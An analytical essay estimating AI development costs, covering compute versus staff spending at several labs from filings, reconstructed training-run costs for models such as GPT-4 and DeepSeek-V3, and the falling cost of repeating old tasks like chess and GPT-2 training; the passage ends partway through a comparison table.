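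How much of the $50 billion will go to research is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that research took about $5 billion of OpenAI's $6.8 billion in compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, OpenAI would spend $37 billion on research compute in 2026, or $33 billion at Anthropic's ratio of 66%. Both figures are extrapolations, and faster growth in the number of users would lower them.

Leaked figures are useful but can mislead. Anthropic's S-1 allows a test, because Epoch AI had already estimated the company's 2025 spending from leaked projections. The projections, obtained by the technology news outlet The Information, showed revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Together these imply total costs of $9.7 billion, of which Epoch AI assigned $6.8 billion to compute. The revenue projection was almost exactly right and the compute estimate was 7%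 too low, but total operating costs were $12.65 billion, so the estimate missed almost a quarter of them. Different definitions of a loss may account for much of the gap. The comparison is fairly reassuring for research costs, because the compute estimate was close.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the share of final training runs

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers in Denain and Wu's comparison, had to disclose their costs when they applied to list their shares in Hong Kong. Epoch AI divided the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (awesomecapital, 2026) reproduces the results. Compute made up 57% to 70% of total spending at the three companies. The 70% figure is Epoch AI's older estimate for Anthropic, which the filed accounts lower to 58%. At Z.ai, research compute alone made up 58%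 of spending in the first half of 2025.

Denain and Wu estimate the share of a company's research compute spending that went into training the models it released. They divide the estimated training cost of the models released in a given period by the company's spending on research compute. The spending figures come from IPO filings for MiniMax and Z.ai, and from press reports for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's estimated share was 9.6% of about $5 billion, or roughly $480 million for all its final training runs.

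For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research computing, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. Denain and Wu calculate this remainder by subtraction, so they do not need to know how much of it went to experiments, synthetic data or unreleased models. Even small experiments add up, since a developer that tries 100 ideas at a twentieth of full scale uses as much computing as five final runs. It may then adopt only a handful of the ideas.

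The remainder is defined to include failed or cancelled models, which may have cost as much as a successful one. A company may also pay for a large run in one year and release the model in the next. Because the data cover only one period for each company, a single delayed release could change the share noticeably.

The conclusion that final runs take a minority of research compute is still fairly robust. OpenAI's final runs would have to cost 5.2 times as much as Denain and Wu estimate to reach half. The factor is 4.1 for Z.ai and 2.2 for MiniMax. MiniMax is the weakest case because an outside estimate of a training cost could plausibly be wrong by that much.

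If the two estimates cover the same period, final runs made up only about 7% of Z.ai's total spending. An estimate of a developer's costs based only on its published training runs will therefore leave out most of its spending. If Anthropic's final runs made up between 10% and 23% of the $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion. This range is rough because the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude.

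These numbers come from sources of very different quality:

| Developer and period | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.33 billion for compute | Filed, for a year with audited accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion for compute | Filed, interim accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion for research compute | Estimate by Tom's Hardware from filed figures |
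| Anthropic, 12 months from October 2026 | $69.8 billion of commitments | Filed, future payments |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion of costs, about $19 billion of it R&D | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion for research compute | Estimate by Epoch AI from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion for compute | Commitment, not yet an expense |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 58% of spending on research compute | Estimate by Epoch AI from company accounts |
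| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 22.6% of research compute on final runs | Estimate by Denain and Wu, partly from the IPO filing |

### Staff and AI agents

If compute takes at least 57% of spending, staff pay can take at most 43%. Epoch AI's range of 29–49% for research staff is a share of development cost, which excludes the cost of serving customers, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether staff's share of spending has fallen.

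Anthropic's growth gives better evidence. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The quarterly compute bill grew 4.8x over the same period, so compute spending per employee rose from about $1.0 million a quarter to $1.9 million. Higher chip prices contributed to that rise. Estimates from press reports put annual staff growth at 3x for Anthropic, close to the filed figure, and 1.7x for OpenAI. OpenAI's headcount is less certain because press reports since 2024 have given numbers about half as high as those from market research firms.

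Anthropic's adjusted results allow a rough estimate of its pay bill. Over the first nine months of 2026, the company reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion, but a profit of $4.08 billion when share-based pay and non-cash donations are excluded. The excluded items therefore came to about $5.3 billion. At least $2 billion of that was a charge for matching donations, which leaves at most $3.3 billion for share-based pay. If all 5,300 employees also received the $350,000 a year that junior research scientists earn, their salaries would add $1.4 billion. The total would be $4.7 billion, a quarter of the compute bill for the same nine months. Headcount was lower for most of the year, which makes the estimate too high, but senior researchers may earn several times as much as junior ones, which would make it too low. Staff costs could be well above this estimate and still be lower than the compute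 bill.

Staff and computing costs are also becoming harder to separate. Researchers now use *AI agents*, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. When Claude writes a program that an engineer would have written, Anthropic pays for computing instead of staff time, and that expense is counted with training and experiments in the $5.93 billion. Some of the growth in research compute may therefore be work that staff would otherwise have done, which would make research budgets harder to compare across years.

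One case gives an idea of the price. In September 2026, according to Sacra, about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and contributed to the identification of an enzyme system. They used 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic charges customers $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Fable 5.1, the most expensive model for which Sacra lists a price. Even if the agents had written every token at that rate, the search would have cost $10,500, or about 60 hours of work by a scientist on $350,000 a year. With Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, it would have cost between $840 and $4,200. (These are customer prices, and Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower. They also exclude the people who set up the search and checked the results.)

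A single search of this kind costs little compared with the company's budget. Anthropic would have had to run about 5,600 of them in six months, or 31 a day, to use up 1% of the $5.93 billion. That is not implausible for a company with thousands of employees who all have access to agents. The hardware could support far more, since Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

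## Reconstructed costs of individual training runs

None of these accounts gives the cost of a single model, and developers seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it from what they can learn about the chips a developer used and how long it used them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. Epoch AI's public table of training costs uses the same approach.

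### From chips to dollars

The first step is to estimate a run's *chip-hours*, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. If the developer has not published these, Cottier and colleagues divide the training compute by the speed each chip probably reached in practice.

Nvidia's A100 chip cost about $15,000 in 2020. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and including the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, so each chip in a working cluster cost about $30,600.

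Chips lose value as better ones arrive. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps 72% of its value each year, in line with past gains in hardware price-performance, and they charge the run for the value lost while it lasts:

hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate of loss that leaves 72% after twelve months. The last step adds the cost of electricity, which depends on the chips' rated power, the fraction of it they draw in practice (about 75% for Nvidia chips), the data centre's cooling and other overheads, and the local electricity price. Electricity averages 9% of the total cost.

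BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, is a good worked example because its developers published its training time of 1,161,261 A100 chip-hours. If the run began 19 months after the first buyers received their A100s, each chip was then worth about $18,400, and the formula gives a cost of roughly $780,000, or $860,000 with electricity at its average share. Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another.

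A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. For BLOOM this gives $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour, compared with about 67 cents for the hardware's lost value. Across all the models Cottier and colleagues studied, rental prices give estimates about twice as high. They prefer the lower figures for frontier models because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

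The two methods could be checked against reported costs for only two models. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy, and the same share of its €3 million grant is about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortized estimate than to the rental one. The training log for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Here the rental estimate of $1.5 million was closer than the amortized estimate of $700,000. But the $2,500 is itself a chosen hourly price, so even a reported cost may depend on how the developer accounts for its hardware.

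Individual estimates are therefore very uncertain. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, that interval runs from $12 million to $160 million.

### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Training costs are harder to estimate for Google's models because Google makes its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. They use the geometric mean of the two figures, roughly $5,200.

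This choice substantially affects the $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra. At the full GPU-equivalent price, the hardware part of the estimate would be 2.3 times as high. Gemini Ultra took about 2.4 times as many operations as GPT-4 but has a lower estimated cost, partly because Google avoids the chip seller's profit margin and partly because the TPU v4 had lost about half its value in the two years between its announcement and the training run.

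For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also include the cost of experiments and staff. They assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. This raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost from under $40 million to $90 million. The evidence for the multiplier is thin. OPT's developers said their total was roughly twice the cost of the largest run. BLOOM's smaller versions took about 63% of that project's compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the main run. At the median of 2.2, the final run accounts for 45% of the compute. Denain and Wu estimate a much lower share for OpenAI, 9.6%, but their figure covers all the company's research, not only work on released models.

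Cottier and colleagues estimate staff costs by counting the contributors named in a model's paper, assuming a share of working time for each, and multiplying by typical pay. For GPT-4, they assume that the 284 contributors each gave about a fifth of their working time, at a median of $330,000 a year including shares. Hardware makes up at most 64% of development cost in each of the four cases, so on these assumptions GPT-4 cost at least $140 million to develop.

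Staff account for 49% of Gemini Ultra's cost, the largest share among the four models. Cottier and colleagues think this is unusually high, partly because the chips were cheap for Google and partly because the Gemini paper names 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. Excluding employees' equity lowers the staff share across the four models from 29–49% to 19–33%.

### The growth rate and the billion-dollar forecast

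The first version of the paper by Cottier and colleagues covers 45 models and finds that the amortized cost of a frontier run has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The current version covers 41 models and finds the same rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The interval is narrower mostly because the confidence level is lower, so it isn't evidence of a more precise estimate.

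The growth rate is more reliable than the individual costs, because an error that changes every model's cost by the same proportion doesn't affect it. Costs calculated from rental prices grow 2.5x a year. Assuming that chips lose value faster or slower changes the costs by 10–15% on average but barely affects their growth. The main exception is that excluding models trained on Google's TPUs raises growth to 3.0x a year, although only 22 models remain.

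Epoch AI now gives a growth rate of 3.5x a year when discussing frontier language models, but provides no interval or method. The 2.4x series starts earlier and includes other kinds of AI, some of which were expensive for their time, and these early costs flatten the long-run trend. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million in 2019, twice as much as GPT-3 a year later. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record cost rose from $40 million to $500 million, or about 3.0x a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the same record and found that, by July 2026, it had still risen only roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

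The estimate of Grok 4's training cost rests on weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on what is known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. At rental prices of around $2 an hour, this comes to $490 million. Adding hardware depreciation to the cost of electricity gives the same total, but both calculations use the 246 million hours, so their agreement does not show that the estimate of hours is right.

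The hours and the estimated 5 × 10^26 operations also imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. If xAI's chips ran at 40%, the same operations would have taken about 350 million hours and cost $700 million. Alternatively, xAI may have used faster low-precision arithmetic, or the run may have been smaller than Epoch AI estimates.

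Cottier and colleagues extended the 2.4x trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In early December 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's cost table was Grok 4's, at $500 million. But the table had no entries for models released in 2026, so it is poor evidence that no run had reached $1 billion.

The table also has no entry for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, more than for any model in the table except Grok 4.

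A training run costing $1 billion has probably already happened. Starting from Grok 4, the record cost would pass $1 billion in January 2026 if it grew 3.5x a year, or in April if it grew 2.4x a year. The money was certainly available, since Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But developers do not have to follow the trend, as OpenAI showed when it chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

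Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. If training costs grow for five years from Grok 4's level, they reach about $260 billion at 3.5x a year but only $40 billion at 2.4x. The projection therefore requires the faster rate if "investment" means amortized cost, but is easier to reach if it means buying the whole cluster.

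### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The most widely quoted training cost of recent years came from the developer itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight language model V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the H800 hours for each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
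|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on instructions and feedback | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called *mixture of experts*. The standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training. To finish in 2.664 million hours, each H800 had to run at about 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is good but not extraordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas and predicts 2.5 million hours, within about 10% of the reported total. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a much lower price per hour.

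DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits the costs of salaries, acquiring data and serving users, and it uses an assumed hourly price rather than what DeepSeek actually paid. The 5,000 hours of later training seem too few to account for the R1-type model whose reasoning ability DeepSeek distilled into V3. V3 also builds on designs that the company had tested in its predecessor, V2.

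DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, by training V3 further with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful answers. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this extra training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour. That total includes an experimental version called R1-Zero and the preparation of some training data. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a similar amount, $530,000, for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, which used 512 H800s for three weeks. The $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1. Adding the cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the research behind the two models.

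Many readers took V3's $5.6 million as the price of competing with OpenAI. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That would put a comparable model at about $280 million, but the most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's table, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, cost $50 million. The claim might make sense if the larger number included experiments, staff or hardware purchases, but then V3's figure should include them too.

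*LLMs4All* (2025) makes a more reasonable comparison, putting GPT-4 at $50–100 million. Stanford's AI Index estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, according to Smart AI Trends (2026). The Index has used rental prices for its estimates, as DeepSeek did, and on that basis V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If costs fell 4.47x a year, as in the first section's worked example, the cost of matching GPT-4 should have fallen about 14-fold by then. The close match is partly luck. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, with results comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of that trend. Even so, most of the saving looks like the ordinary fall in fixed-capability cost, which V3 made visible to people who had not been following it.

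Frontier labs also pay for the research that leads up to the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly 900 times V3's figure on research compute, excluding salaries.

The choice of accounting method matters almost as much as the choice of model:

| What the figure covers | BLOOM | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $0.8–0.9 million | About $4 million | $40 million |
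| Final run, rental price | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | $78 million |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | About $12 million | About $100 million | $800 million |

Two of the V3 figures are rough illustrations, based on the assumptions that each H800 cost $25,000 and was a year old when training began. They include Cottier and colleagues' usual allowances for servers, networks and energy. BLOOM's purchase figure uses the A100 price above for each of its 384 chips. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, V3's middle figure would range from $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

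GPT-4's cluster cost about 140 times V3's rental figure, but the two final runs differ only 14-fold at rental prices, so comparing a purchase cost with a rental cost exaggerates the gap tenfold. The bottom row may still be the relevant one for a company deciding whether it can afford a run at all. If nobody will rent it 2,048 suitable chips for eight weeks, it needs roughly $100 million before it can start a $5.6 million run, although it can reuse the chips afterwards.

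## Old tasks run again: chess, solvers, image recognition and GPT-2

The reconstructions above compare different models and rest on guesses about chips and prices. A more direct approach is to take something an old system did, do it again with newer methods or machines, and compare the two bills. The yearly factor then depends only on the two costs and the time between them:

yearly factor = (first cost ÷ later cost)^(1 ÷ years)

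If the cost of a task falls from $1,000 to $10 over a decade, it falls by an average factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.58, each year. If the task runs on the same computer both times, the whole saving comes from software.

### Chess: new programs on old machines

Old chess programs still run, and the Elo rating system can compare any two players, human or not. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points lower would score about one point in eleven games.

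Chess programs such as MIT's Mac Hack played in tournaments against people in the 1960s, but the yearly ratings used in the best experiments start in 1984, when a small dedicated chess computer led the list with 1,631 points. In 2005 a program on an ordinary PC passed the best human players.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still let Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, play at Kasparov's 1997 level of about 2,850 points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) explains how he tested this without old machines. He had Stockfish play long series of games against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, measured the loss in rating, and then halved the time again. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered the rating by only 14 points, while the last, from 8,500 positions to 4,300, lowered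 it by 335.

He then used benchmarks of old processors to work out which year's PC could examine enough positions. His first answer was a 486 from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. His second version measured positions directly instead of converting from MIPS, and moved the date to 1997. PCs running the software of their own time did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress. The 1997 date is uncertain, because he allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. Interpolating in his ladder gives a requirement of about 83,000 positions per move, or 3,700 a second at his time limit, which is below his benchmark of 6,200 a second for a 1995 Pentium.

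The saving in computing power looks very large when measured from Deep Blue. By Moravec's conversion, an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to search as fast as Deep Blue did, while Hippke's first estimate for Stockfish 8 is 68 MIPS. That is a 44,000-fold fall in 19 years, or 1.8x a year. If Stockfish needs four times as much, as the later date would suggest, the rate is 1.6x. But starting from Deep Blue makes the fall look larger, since its designers relied on very fast special chips and fairly simple methods. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a set of chess experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and warned there against this kind of comparison, between an engine on a very expensive old machine and one on a cheap modern machine.

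### Chess: old programs on new machines

Christiano proposed running old and new programs on both old and new hardware. Hippke (2021) carried out the missing half of this experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, using Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s. Rebel had been rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a rented modern server, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From these results, Hippke estimates that Rebel was 941 ± 63 points behind Stockfish, which gives it a rating of 2,689 on the modern hardware.

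| Program | Mid-1990s PC | Modern server |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,870 (version 8) | 3,630 (version 13) |

The figure of 2,870 is interpolated from Hippke's ladder at 90,000 positions per move, the number he assigns to the old Pentium. The other three figures come from his experiment and the rating lists he used.

Hippke attributes 23% of the total gain of 1,215 points to hardware and 77% to software, assuming that the hardware improves first, while the program is still Rebel. If the software improves first, it gains 455 points on the old PC and the new hardware adds another 760, making the shares 63% hardware and 37% software. Part of that reversal comes from using an older Stockfish for the old PC, where version 13 would probably do better too. The order of the improvements would still matter, because new software gains much more from a fast machine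 than old software does. The claim that chess progress was "three quarters software" is therefore incomplete without that order.

The level of play matters just as much to the cost of a fixed capability. To match Rebel's original 2,415 points, Stockfish 8 needs about 17,000 positions per move, only about five times fewer than Rebel's 90,000. To match Rebel on modern hardware, Stockfish 13 needs 20,000 positions, 800 times fewer than Rebel's 16 million. These ratios are approximate because a position takes a different amount of work in each program. Hippke explains the small gain at low levels by saying that no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine.

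Hippke's comparison over a shorter period is probably the most useful one for costs, because both programs and both computers were good for their time. Stockfish 13 (2021) needs 375,000 positions per move to equal Stockfish 3 (2013) at 10 million, which is 27 times fewer, or a fall of 1.5x a year. Over the same eight years, good PC processors priced under about $1,000 became eight times as fast, or 1.3x a year. Together, these two improvements cut the cost of playing at Stockfish 3's level about 210-fold, or roughly by half every year. Hippke based the 375,000 figure on only ten games, but he found a similar ratio in the other direction, with Stockfish 3 needing 32 times the computing to match Stockfish 13.

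Neural networks don't fit this design as well. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s Pentium, and larger networks may not fit in an old machine's memory. Some new methods are cheaper only once the hardware they need exists, so hardware and software are not fully separate causes.

### Mathematical solvers and Grace's six domains

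Chess might be unusual, so it helps to look at other problems with a long record. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected performance data on chess and Go programs, logical satisfiability, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, mixed integer programming and some machine learning. She found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress. If that compares growth rates, and hardware improves 1.5x a year, then software improves by between 1.22x and 1.5x a year. Most of the gains came in small steps that formed fairly smooth curves over several years.

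This is much more modest than some official claims. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a council of scientists advising the US president, which wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Thompson and Sherry (2022) object in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that such bold claims have often relied on poor data or a narrow choice of problems. They went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to get a wider sample.

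Grace's own selection also has this weakness. It includes mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. AI Impacts, a research group that maintains a summary of her report, notes that people drew attention to mixed integer programming because its solvers had already improved so much. Progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

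Fichte and colleagues (2020) ran a crossed experiment like the chess one, the "time leap challenge", on satisfiability solvers, which look for true and false values that make a long logical formula true. According to a summary by Gwern, a writer who collects examples of large software speedups, performance rose about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2020. Software contributed slightly more than hardware, and new solvers on old computers beat old solvers on new ones. Solving twice as many hard problems can take far more than twice the computing, so a 2.5-fold gain in performance need not mean a 2.5-fold fall in cost. The result is therefore better evidence about the split between hardware and software than about prices.

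### Image recognition: AlexNet and DAWNBench

For chess and solvers, the cost is for running a program, but for image recognition and language models, people have repeated the training. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did the first careful study of this kind in 2020. They measured how much training compute it took to match AlexNet, the network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. By 2019, it took 44 times less compute than the original training, which is a fall of 1.7x a year, or a halving every 15 months.

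Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their 44-fold figure leaves out cheaper hardware. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown 1.41x a year over the long run. At that rate, the same computation would become about 11 times cheaper over seven years. Together, the two gains would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet's accuracy nearly 500-fold, or 2.4x a year.

DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford researchers started in 2017, measured cost directly in dollars. Entrants trained an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, and one ranking compared the cost of the cloud computing they used. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. According to figures from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training a classifier to the same accuracy fell at least 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, or 3.8x a year.

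Removing hardware gains of 1.41x a year leaves 2.7x, well above the 1.7x for AlexNet. One likely reason is the starting point. AlexNet's accuracy was a record at the time, but by 2017 classifiers had been passing 93% for several years, and nobody had much reason to reach exactly that accuracy as cheaply as possible until there was a ranking. A price decline measured from a contest's first entry therefore includes savings that were available before the contest began.

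### GPT-2: from $43,000 to $48

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the language model before GPT-3, in 2019. Its former researcher Andrej Karpathy has repeated the exercise several times with public code. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, Karpathy puts the original at 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. (The $8 bought an hour on a TPU v3 *device*, which contains several chips, so he presumably means 32 devices. With 32 single chips the cost would have been lower.)

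The newest runs aim to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a small public program for training a chatbot from scratch, includes a list of the fastest times to beat that score on eight H100s, which rent for about $24 an hour in total.

| Date | Run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original, 168 hours on TPUs | $43,000 |
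| 2024 | Karpathy's earlier replication | $672 |
| October 2025 | First version of nanochat, 12 hours | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The October figure follows from Willison's note that 12 hours was enough to slightly outperform GPT-2. The 2024 run targeted a different test, so it is only loosely comparable with the others in the series. RepoPilot, an automated summary of code projects, lists one more record of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026, from an automated search for improvements. That would bring the cost to about $40.

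Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5x a year, when the record low was $73. At $48, the fall is 900-fold, or 2.6x a year. The cost fell sixfold between October and March, but mostly because people were improving a new program, so annualizing that drop would be misleading.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that the 600-fold fall in cost combines 6x from lower hardware prices, 2.5x from better use of the hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. He says he has no experience training such models. His guesses can be compared with the reported runs.

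| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Implied by the reported runs |
|---|---|---|
| More peak speed per dollar | 6x | 6.3x |
| Running closer to peak speed | 2.5x | 3.9x |
| Fewer operations | 40x | 24x |
| Total | 600x | 590x |

The right-hand column is calculated as follows. A TPU v3 device cost $8 an hour and had a peak speed of about 420 trillion operations a second. An H100 costs $3 an hour and has a peak of 989 trillion at 16-bit precision, which is 6.3 times as many operations per dollar. GPT-2 has 1.6 billion parameters, and Karpathy says it trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. At six operations per parameter per token, the original run needed 9.6 × 10^20 operations, while the January nanochat run needed about 4 × 10^19, or 24 times fewer. On these figures, the original run used only 12% of its hardware's peak speed and the new one 46%, a gain of 3.9x.

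The 100 billion tokens are the least certain figure in this calculation. OpenAI repeated its data about ten times, and Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, thinks that number could be three times too high or too low. If OpenAI trained on three times as many tokens, the saving in operations becomes 72x, and better use of the hardware contributes only 1.3x. A 24-fold saving over seven years is 1.6x a year, and the threefold uncertainty gives a range of 1.3x to 1.8x. Even 1.8x is well below the threefold yearly gain in the first section's worked example.

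Gundlach breaks down the $672 replication in a similar way, but credits hardware with a gain of 10x or more by 2024. He uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak. With the ordinary peak, the hardware gain is 5.5x, and the remaining gain, which he attributes to better use of the hardware, rises from 2.25x to about 4.5x. He also estimates that Karpathy's 2024 run needed about a third as many operations as the original, so most of the 24-fold saving seems to have come after that run.

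Better data may be the largest single source of the saving, and it is the hardest to interpret. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat at first used a carefully filtered collection of educational text. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, so educational text should help. In March 2026, replacing that collection with Nvidia's ClimbMix cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, with no other change listed. A modern developer does pay less for the same score, but some of the saving may come from data that suits this test, and the saving might be smaller for other things GPT-2 could do.

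### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a related contest that also fixes the data. Contributors use eight H100s to train a language model to a set prediction error on the same collection of web text as fast as they can. The main track starts from the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes the Karpathy code that the contest started from, when it was running on older chips.

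METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. At $24 an hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents. A post listed in Backlist (2026) claims a further improvement to 77 seconds in June.

A factor of 31 in 22 months is 6.6x a year. Gundlach gets 1.6x a year from nearly the same number because he spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2. METR's classification of the records helps to decide which rate to use in forecasts. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries account for 6.7x of the speedup, ideas they adapted for 3.0x, and ideas they invented for only 1.6x. Just one of the first 20 records relied on an invention. The starting code was a plain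 2019-style recipe, so contributors could begin by adding techniques that the field had already discovered. The 6.6x rate therefore mainly measures how fast a motivated group can apply known techniques, and 1.6x a year is the better guide to how fast the field produces new savings. The invented ideas alone come to about 1.3x a year, although later records contain more of them.

The contest holds data constant, so the 1.6x a year excludes any gain from better text. Gundlach's rough allowance for data raises the total since 2019 from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2x a year. METR cites two other totals for the same period. Parker Whitfill's is a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware, or 2.6x a year, and Gundlach's is a reduction of about 75-fold in cost, or 1.9x a year. The estimated saving in operations is similar throughout, at 1.6x to 1.7x a year, and the totals differ because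 of what else they include.

By METR's count, straightforward or moderately difficult changes produced about 21x of the 31x. One of them, a switch to a newly released software library, made training 30% faster. The records also included at least one important discovery, the Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it. Four recent records are credited to a person and an AI agent together. One of those agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

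### Comparing the rates

| Task | First result | Later result | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at Kasparov's level | 1997: about 3 million MIPS | 2016 software: 68 MIPS | 44,000x | 1.8x |
| Chess at Stockfish 3's level | 2013: 10 million positions a move | 2021: 375,000 positions | 27x | 1.5x |
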